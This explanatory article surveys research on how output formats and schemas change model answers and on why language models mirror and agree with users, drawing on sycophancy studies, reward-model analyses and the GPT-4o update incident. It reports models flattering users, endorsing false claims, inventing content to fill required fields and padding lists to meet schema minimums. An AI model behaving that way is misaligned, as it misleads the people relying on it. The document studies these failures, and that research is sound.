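The output has to start with an opening brace, so the model can't begin with "Sure, here's the category". The field names and punctuation are almost entirely fixed too. The model has a real choice only when it picks one of the three categories and when it picks "true" or "false".

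Now suppose a customer writes "Same problem as last week, see screenshot", but the screenshot failed to upload. If each category is a single token, the probabilities at that point might look like this:

| Next word | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | .60 | 0 |
| billing | .20 | .57 |
| bug | .12 | .34 |
| account | .03 | .09 |
| anything else | .05 | 0 |

The three permitted words had a combined probability of .35, so the software divides each word's probability by .35. If it then picks the most likely word, it records "billing". The support team sees the same label it would see on a message about a double charge, although the model originally gave "billing" a probability of only .20.

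Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this procedure can't lower the chance of a correct answer that the schema permits, because at every step the software divides the probability of the correct token by a number no greater than 1. If the lost screenshot showed an invoice, the chance of the right label has risen from .20 to .57, but if the right label is "unclear", which the schema doesn't permit, its chance has dropped from .60 to zero.

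The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. In practice, a strict format often changes both.

### What a strict format costs

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether requiring a format makes models worse at reasoning. They gave six open-weight models, which anyone can download, problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers either in free text or in one of four formats, including JSON and XML, which marks fields with tags. Accuracy differed significantly from free text in 76 of 144 comparisons, and was lower with the format in 72 of those. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost an average of 5.8 percentage points when the prompt asked for a format and 8.0 when the software also enforced it.

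Most of the loss came from asking for the format, which lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points in a comparison with identical prompts. Enforcing the format lowered them by another 1.6. One likely reason is that models wrote out less of their working. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and correct answers most often became wrong where the format changed their length most, whether it made them longer or shorter.

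Having the model answer freely first and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. This method roughly doubles the number of tokens, so it makes more sense for a pricing analysis than for sorting thousands of tickets, which needs little reasoning.

Adding the format afterward also helped with prose. An AI judge gave Qwen3-32B's writing an average score of 56.7% when it wrote freely and about seven points less when it had to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. Removing the markup before judging didn't improve the score, which suggests that the writing itself was worse. When the model wrote freely and then added the LaTeX, its score fell by only half a point.

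Some newer commercial models don't seem to lose accuracy when the prompt asks for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were slightly more accurate on average when it did. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok gained between 4 and 13 points, apparently because a template with a field for reasoning led them to work through the clues more carefully. Lee and colleagues can't say whether these models avoid the loss because of special training or something else, since the companies don't publish enough about them.

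However, when the software forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which fit the schema. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, failed in a similar way in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). It solved only 10% of hard mathematics problems when it had to reply with a function call, a structured message that tells another program what to do. It wrote only the contents of the call, with no reasoning before them. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of result "wrong answer, valid schema".

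Nguyen and colleagues also found that the prompt causes most of the loss, but in their tests on eleven open models, enforcement did no harm and usually helped. The results probably differ because the two studies scored unreadable answers differently. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer even when it broke the format, so making answers readable through enforcement added little to the score. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it. Their scoring is closer to the support desk's situation, where a label the program can't read is as useless as a wrong one.

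A schema helps more when it contains true information about the answer. When Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-2B join the last letters of four names, a schema that allowed exactly four letters raised its accuracy from 62.9% to 68.7%. Restricting the reasoning helps less reliably. Forcing a model to start with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

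### When the form has no place for the right answer

The proof fails when the schema excludes the correct answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what models do in that case. Usman showed thirteen models a social media post with its like and reply counts, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. Some prompts asked for prose, some for JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, and others for JSON that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a typical reaction. Any specific claim about the reaction had to be invented. The table shows how often six of the models made such a claim.

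| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent things. The GPT-5.5 results clearly support this, since its prose answers almost always stated that it had no data. The evidence from the other models is weaker. Eight of the nine open models invented a reaction more than 80% of the time even in prose, so the form could not raise their rates much. The last column also partly reflects the test's design, because a model could only fill in the form falsely or break it. Haiku broke it every time and explained why in prose, which is honest but would crash a program that expects JSON.

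The type of field also mattered. In a second test, the models had to describe a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment such as "frustrated" in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation from the customer, writing "no quote available" instead. The fixed list of sentiments left no room for such a remark. When the prompt included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the missing evidence explains their errors and refusals.

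A warning in the prompt may not stop a model from filling in required fields without data. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment without data. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 and three open models still inferred it every time, while the warning completely stopped another open model, Phi-4, from doing so. Usman ran only ten trials per model, but a developer who adds a schema to a carefully worded prompt should check that the prompt's warnings still work.

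Adding an "unclear" category to the ticket schema would fix the lost-screenshot example, because the model already gave "unclear" the highest probability. The same fix won't work for every model. All nine open models in Usman's main test invented a reaction in at least 60% of trials when they could have answered "insufficient evidence". Under constrained decoding, five of them never used that option or a blank for the sentiment, themes or typical reaction, in 40 trials each. Two of those five used the option 12 times in total for the level of controversy, a less important field. Usman interprets this as the models declining to abstain where it matters, but it may only mean that they gave the option too little probability in those fields.

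Some prompts tell the model to guess. The one in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells it to use the first permitted value when a required value is missing and the schema has no default. This keeps the output valid, but at the support desk the model would label every unreadable message "billing" because that category comes first. *ExtractBench* (2026) handles missing data better. When the document has no value for a field, it accepts an explicit blank as correct and counts any other answer as invented.

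A minimum number of entries can have a similar effect. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open models to list items from 558 real documents, such as the requests in emails or the medications in clinical case reports. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three entries. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence of explanation and "Thanks, Alan". All three entries appear in the email, so a check against the source would not catch the mistake.

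Without a stated minimum, 34.5% of the lists were already too long. The share rose to 55.4% when the prompt contained a schema with a minimum higher than the true number of items, and to 90.1% when constrained decoding enforced that minimum. A minimum didn't lengthen the lists when documents had enough items, so the padding came from requiring more items than the document contained. Several larger open models, including Kimi K3, also padded their lists. Commercial models may do so less often. In Usman's trials with invented-content prompts, GPT-5.5 filled a list that had a minimum length in only 3 of 20 support tickets.

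None of the remedies that Barali and Paudel tried worked fully. Allowing "N/A" under the enforced minimum reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. Telling the model to list whatever was available if there were fewer items removed the padding on average, but the share of real items missing from the lists rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. Sending a short list back with the error message, as some software does automatically, made the problem much worse. Among the lists that Qwen3.5-9B had to redo, the share with too many entries rose from 10% to 69%. With reasoning switched on, the model often wrote that the document had too few items and then padded the list anyway.

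A business template can limit an answer in the same way. Suppose the manager who wants to raise the price to $55 gives the model a memo template with the headings "Recommendation", "Reasons to proceed" and "Timeline". The model can truthfully report the higher costs and the low churn after the last increase under "Reasons to proceed", but the template has no heading for the customer survey or the rival's unchanged price. If the model copies the format exactly, it also adopts the manager's selection of evidence.

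If the heading were "Three reasons to proceed", the model would need another reason and could take "price overdue for correction" from the manager's notes. That is an opinion, but it would pass a check against the source, as "Thanks, Alan" did. These experiments used extraction forms rather than memos, so they don't show how often a model would add an objection that the template has no place for. A heading for reasons against the rise would at least give the objection a place, but it should allow "none found", or the model may invent objections.

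### Copied mistakes

Programmers usually want an assistant to copy the style of the surrounding code but not its errors. Both are patterns in the context, and a model can continue either. In 2021, OpenAI reported that Codex, an early model for writing code, wrote worse code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one. This happened even when the prompt asked for correct code, and the gap was wider for larger models.

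*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) looked at code that had once contained bugs. In one case, GPT-3.5 completed a program with `getPathIterator(null)`, the incorrect call that had caused the original bug. This resembles the Codex result but may have a different cause. Public code collections often contain both the faulty and the corrected version of a program, so the model may have learned the faulty version in training rather than copied an error from its prompt.

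The Codex experiment is better evidence of copying, because it compared clean and faulty prompts. But both models are several generations old, so these results can't show how often today's coding assistants repeat a user's bugs. The cause matters to the programmer because cleaning up a file can stop a model from copying the errors in it but won't remove a faulty pattern the model learned in training.

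## Why do models mirror their users?

Language models mirror their users partly because they continue whatever text they are given. Some mirroring may also come from the answers people reward when developers train the model to be an assistant. A model may also infer what the user thinks and adjust its answer. The first cause best explains copied layout, words and grammar, while the other two mainly explain copied opinions.

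### Continuing the text

Most text continues in the style it began in. A list that starts with bullets usually keeps them, and a formal letter rarely ends in slang. Learning this pattern during pretraining helps a model predict the next token, so it learns to continue a layout or register without anyone rewarding it for matching a user.

Researchers have found parts of the network that do some of this copying. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and some of them, called induction heads, specialize in repeating sequences. Suppose the manager's notes contain "price overdue for correction" and the model's answer has just reached the word "overdue". If each word is one token, an induction head works like this:

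1. A head in an earlier layer of the network has already marked each position with the token that came before it. The position of "for" in the notes therefore carries the mark "overdue".
2. The induction head compares the current token, "overdue", with all these marks and finds the match at "for".
3. It copies "for" into the computation of the next token, which makes "for" more likely.
4. Once the answer contains "overdue for", the same steps make "correction" more likely.

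The process can also copy a layout. Each line of the manager's notes starts with a hyphen, so an induction head would make a hyphen more likely after each line break in the answer.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads and a way to find them. A researcher gives the model a string of random tokens twice in a row, so the model can predict the second half only by copying the first. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and classified seven of its 1,024 attention heads as induction heads.

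Models also reuse a user's grammar with different words, which repeating tokens can't explain. Psychologists call this structural priming when people do it. In Eberstadt's study, the odds that a reply contained a given grammar rule were two to four times higher when the rule came from the line the model was answering than when it came from an unrelated line. This held for all sixteen models, including the eight with only pretraining, so the effect doesn't depend on instruction tuning or preference training. It was stronger for rare rules, which a reply is less likely to contain by chance. Some of the effect may come from the topic, because two lines about the same thing often need similar constructions.

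Instruction tuning partly counteracts this cause by teaching the model to answer in an assistant's voice instead of continuing in the user's. That may be why chatbots keep so much of their own style.

Texts also tend to express the same opinion throughout. An article that opens by calling a price "overdue for correction" will probably still support raising it at the end, so a model could learn some viewpoint mirroring just from predicting text. Chen and colleagues found evidence of this in Llama-3.1-8B, where a small set of attention heads carries a stated opinion to where the model answers. Seven of the ten strongest such heads were already among the ten strongest in the pretrained model. However, the heads that were strongest after later training had less than half as much effect before it.

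### Preference training

In preference training, developers often fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score called a reward. The usual link between rewards and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

> P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made, and then train the assistant to write answers with high rewards. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly.

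Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer answers that match their beliefs. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. These features alone predicted 71.3% of the human choices in pairs set aside for testing. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, all else being equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

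At six points, an answer that matches the user's beliefs would beat an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. In the formula, that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24. Such a small tilt can grow in training, because the assistant learns to seek high rewards, not to agree in proportion to the votes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this training, in which

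> new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer earns 0.24 more than every correction. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by e^(0.24β):

| β | Odds of agreeing grow by a factor of | Share of answers that agree |
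|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 40% |
| 10 | 11 | 73% |

The values of β are only illustrative. A small tilt toward correction would grow in the same way and make agreement rarer. The result also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. A model that agreed with the claim 0.1% of the time would still agree just 1.1% of the time at a β of 10.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with users by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more candidates increased agreement with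 the mistake on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and reduced it on the others.

Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes as its reinforcement learning progressed. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a different model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the users' mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so some of its sycophancy must have come from earlier stages of training.

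### When people prefer agreement

A preference for agreement is harmful only if the user is wrong, and Sharma and colleagues' six points don't separate justified from unjustified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two in three collections of human choices. They calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

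| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was a tie. People often favored agreement when it was appropriate, such as when a factual claim was valid, and a good assistant should learn that preference. These results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from people who like flattery.

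The large exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly preferred answers that validated invalid moral claims. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that raters are more biased toward agreement when they wrote the message themselves, because they may share its mistake. This could explain the exception, since Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own messages. But the collections also differ in topics, instructions and participants, so this comparison can't confirm the conjecture.

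A reward model could learn the wrong lesson even from justified preferences. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward agreeing with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the human choices, so they can't say how often it happens.

Researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. For supportiveness, it instructed the judge to reward answers that "validate [the user's] views". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B on the choices of judges that followed such instructions, or of judges told to favor the opposite value.

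After ten training steps, the two groups of models differed by only 0.34 percentage points in how often they agreed inappropriately. After 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points: 39.88% for the models trained on the chosen values and 36.93% for the others. Because the researchers chose the values to produce an effect, the size of the gap is weak evidence about commercial models. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a well-meant instruction to an AI judge can make a model agree more, and that the effect can grow during training.

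### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of such training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

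The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

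Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's changed tone and style. The automated evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because, much like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers.

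OpenAI's account fits the theory that training can amplify a small preference for agreement. It doesn't prove that the ratings caused the change, since the company altered several things at once and doesn't report a test that removed only the ratings.

### Inferring what the user thinks

A model can also adopt a user's opinion without copying their words. To do so, it has to infer what the user believes and let that affect the answer. Chen and colleagues traced this process inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

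Researchers selected factual questions that the model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". They ran each question with and without the opinion and recorded the model's internal activity. Then they copied parts of the activity from the run without the opinion into the same places in the run with it. If replacing a part restored the correct answer, that part had carried the opinion's influence.

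The opinion began to affect the last position in the prompt at around layer 12, but the model's answer wasn't settled until layer 17. The researchers kept only questions on which the model had wrongly agreed with the opinion. Replacing the output of four attention heads lowered the share of these wrong answers from 100% to 13.5%.

In another version, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example writing "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of "hydrogen". Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. The heads apparently carry something like a pointer to the user's preferred option. When the researchers moved a head's output into an unrelated question, little of the old wrong answer carried over.

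These heads represent what a user thinks about one question, which doesn't show that the model represents lasting traits, such as the user's politics or profession. The evidence on traits comes from the models' answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user made inappropriate agreement more common in all 14 models they tested, while a profile of someone else had little effect. But models don't act on every trait. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and the rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

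A model may follow a user's opinion because it treats the opinion as evidence, rather than to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with two versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Claude 5. They added to each question a claim that supported a wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when it was described as more accurate.

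The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases. If models agreed only to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. But preference training could still have created the habit, since a model that learned to agree when users would see its answers might keep agreeing when they won't. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user seems to have some special influence.

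This explanation implies that mirroring is harder to remove without side effects. Claude Opus 5 mirrored users much less than Claude Sonnet 5, but it also ignored useful corrections. Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong.

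### Does copying the form lead to agreement?

Suppose the manager gets back five bullets that mention "churn" and "correction" and recommend charging $55. Copying the manager's format and wording may have contributed to the recommendation. The model's answer so far is part of its context, so opening with "the timing of the correction" could make it less likely to object to the price rise later. Or the style and the recommendation may have separate causes, in which case the model would also have recommended $55 in a formal memo.

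Chen and colleagues' results suggest that opinion mirroring and literal copying have separate causes. None of the ten main opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was an induction head, and their copying scores were close to zero. The hydrogen example also shows that an opinion can change the model's answer when there are no shared words to copy.

Training also seems to affect the two kinds of mirroring differently. The main opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B became more than twice as influential after its later training. In Eberstadt's study, which included the same model, instruction tuning made models less likely to reuse a given grammar rule when the size of the reply was held constant. If a single mechanism produced both kinds of mirroring, they would probably rise or fall together. This is only indirect evidence, because the studies measured different things and the tuned models' total overlap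 in grammar rose.

Sycophancy seems to have more than one mechanism. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviors: agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims, and giving praise. For each, they averaged a model's internal activity over examples with the behavior and subtracted the average over examples without it. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it answers should strengthen the behavior.

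In Qwen3-30B, the patterns for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers and nearly unrelated by layer 25. The pattern for praise was separate throughout. Strengthening agreement with false claims barely changed the other two behaviors, and the researchers found similar results in other models. Praise can also occur without a change of opinion. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most such praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work.

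Even two ways of giving in to a user can depend on partly different heads. When the user in Chen and colleagues' study asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer, only four of the ten main heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. So there is little reason to assume that models copy a user's bullet points and opinions through the same mechanism. But none of these studies measured whether the model also copied the user's layout or tone.

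Models can agree with users even when the format of their answers is fixed, though some do so far more often than others. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) asked 22 models multiple-choice questions and required the same JSON format every time. Half of the prompts included a false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-5 followed the claim 4% of the time, while the small Qwen 2.5-1.5B followed it 94% of the time. The study didn't compare JSON with free text, so it doesn't show whether copying a user's format would have led to more agreement.

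A more direct test would change the user's wording in a neutral way. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines how tag questions affect sycophancy in 106 models. But a tag such as "right?" isn't neutral because it invites agreement, which could explain any effect.

None of these studies establishes whether copying form causes agreement. To test this, researchers could send a model the same figures and the same opinion in several styles, and for each style tell it either to keep or to drop that style in its answer. If the recommendation changed with the style of the answer, then style would be affecting the recommendation. They could also switch off the opinion heads and check whether the model still copied bullets and tone. So far, the evidence for separate causes comes mostly from fairly small models answering factual questions. It is much weaker for tone and for open-ended advice,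 such as whether to raise a price.

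## How far do a user's known opinions shape a model's answers?

The effect of a user's opinion on a model's answer ranges from negligible to decisive, depending on the model, the topic and how the opinion enters the context. A user can state it in one sentence, build it into a question or reveal it over weeks of conversation. Researchers often measure the effect with a paired-prompt test, in which they ask the same question twice, change only the user's stated opinion and compare the answers.

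### Stating a belief

A plain "I believe the answer is (B)" can sway many models on multiple-choice questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that agreement rates in *When Truth Is Overridden* averaged 63.7% across seven model families and ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some newer models are much more resistant. When Celebi and colleagues added a false claim from a supposed expert, GPT-4 followed it 80% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it at most 11% of the time. Models were more easily swayed on international law than on elementary mathematics.

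The wording of an opinion matters too. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, all seven models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6% on average. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which statements drew substantially more sycophancy than questions. The manager's "go to $55 in Jan" is therefore likely to influence an answer more than "Some people here want $55" or "Is $55 a good idea?"

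Models don't always defer to the user. Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 by having the user and an outside source each back a different wrong answer. When the models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source that looked more trustworthy. But a user can gain that trust by citing a tool, since most models gave nearly as much weight to a user who merely reported what a lookup tool had returned as to a result they got from the tool directly.

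A stated belief may also have little effect on a yes-or-no answer. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Half of the prompts stated the user's belief and then asked a question about it. The researchers used each belief and its opposite, and phrased the question both ways, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the user's belief would match it about 50% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 43% to 57%, depending on the topic.

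The other prompts asked the model to focus on reasons that supported or challenged the user's view. The verdict matched the requested side in 63% to 84% of cases. For the triangle, the rate was 75%. Only half of the triangle requests called for a false answer, so the models must have answered falsely in at least half of the cases where the request required it. Some explanations used spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. A user who asks only for supporting reasons may therefore also get a different verdict.

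Verdicts are a crude measure of viewpoint mirroring, however, because they leave out which evidence an answer emphasizes.

### Building the belief into the question

A manager who asks "How should we announce the correction to $55?" implies that the price rise is right without saying so. The model can draft the announcement, or it can first point out that 12% of customers said they would look for another supplier.

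In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models accept such assumptions. ELEPHANT is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for what they call social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's desired self-image too much. It tests whether models validate the user's feelings, give vague advice instead of clear guidance, accept the user's framing, and take the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is.

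On 3,027 requests for advice, eleven models accepted the user's framing in 88% of their answers, compared with 60% for human answers. Because most human answers also accepted the framing, and disputing every premise would be tiresome, the gap of 28 percentage points is more informative than the 88%. The researchers also collected 3,777 statements from Reddit that contain a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time, ranging from 78% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 95% for GPT-5. The researchers had no human answers to these statements for comparison.

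For moral conflicts, the benchmark uses posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other side. They then asked the models for a one-word verdict on each version, and separately for an open-ended answer.

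| Model | Cleared both sides | Accepted both sides' framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 80% |
| Average of all eleven models | 48% | 76% |

GPT-5 rarely told both sides of a dispute that they were not at fault, but it usually accepted each side's account of what the dispute was about. A user who checked only its verdicts would miss this. Clearing both sides is harder to defend than accepting both accounts, which isn't always a mistake because two people can describe a quarrel differently without either assuming anything false.

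Preference training may not be the main reason models accept a user's framing. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in several preference datasets. The preferred answers were more validating and less direct, but they accepted the user's framing about as often as the rejected ones.

GPT-4o labeled the free answers in these tests. It matched the majority verdict of three human annotators at least 83% of the time for each behavior, so the percentages are approximate. The models are also fairly old. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran parts of the benchmark on newer ones. They sent the same prompts through the consumer apps and through the API, the connection that developers use to build a model into their own software. Averaged over the four behaviors, sycophancy was more common in the app for three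 of the four models:

| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on moral conflicts, clearing both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% in the app. Every prompt started a new conversation, so earlier messages can't explain the gaps. The companies' standing instructions might explain them, but Klem and Peters couldn't isolate the effect of any one feature. Most research on sycophancy uses APIs, so its figures may be too low for the apps.

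### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues studied how models mirror users they have learned about over time. They separately measured two kinds of excessive mirroring: agreement sycophancy, in which overly agreeable or flattering answers reflect the user's positive self-image, and perspective sycophancy, in which answers reflect the user's viewpoint.

The 38 students in the two-week study came from eleven American colleges and used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model. They averaged 90 queries each, ranging from 14 to 277. The full conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens, and the topics included coursework, budgeting, health and travel.

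To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers picked ten posts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They had ChatGPT rewrite each post as a general scenario that any student might describe, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" Five models answered in at most 75 words, either with no context or with one of three additions:

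- the student's full conversation history
- a memory profile that a model had built from that history
- unrelated synthetic conversations of about the same length

An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the percentage-point change with each kind of personal context.

| Model | No context | Conversation history | Memory profile |
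|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate rose from under a third to about three quarters. Surprisingly, the short profile had much more effect than the full conversations it came from. One possible reason is that Jain and colleagues supplied the profile with an instruction to personalize the answer. They suggest that such instructions may matter more than what the model knows about the user, but they didn't test the profile without the instruction, so their results can't separate the two effects.

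Agreement also rose with the synthetic conversations, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. These conversations contained nothing about the user, so the increase can't be mirroring in the strict sense. Jain suggests in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Much of the effect of the real conversations on these three models may therefore have had little to do with the user. The Llama results are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts and the researchers excluded 55% of its synthetic conversations and 38% of its real ones.

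The judge was again GPT-4o. On a sample of 300 answers, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time, so it probably mislabeled nearly one answer in five. If it made the same mistakes with and without context, they would mostly have made the measured differences too small, but the differences could be too large if it missed gentle criticism more often in personalized answers.

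The sample was only 38 students, and all of their conversations were with one model. It was big enough to detect large average effects but not to show which users or topics produce them. Neither gender nor political views made a significant difference, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate one. Commercial services may also build and use memory profiles differently.

### Political explanations

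To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked the students to rate how close the models' answers were to their own political views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini answered the prompt "Explain one policy the US government could implement for…" on ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. For each topic, the student saw two answers in random order, one written with their conversation history and one written without it.

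Having the conversation history made no significant difference on average. The researchers also had each model guess the student's politics from the conversations, and the student rated the guess for accuracy. GPT-4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%. The more accurate the guess, the closer the model's explanations came to that student's views. A very accurate guess, compared with one that was not at all accurate, was associated with a rise in closeness of about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

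Those shifts are modest on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini's answers already scored 3.22 without any history, which left less room for a rise. But the prompt asked for a single policy, so the model could mirror a user just by choosing which policy to explain. A liberal and a conservative student could each get an accurate, neutral-sounding paragraph about a policy they already liked, without seeing what the model had left out.

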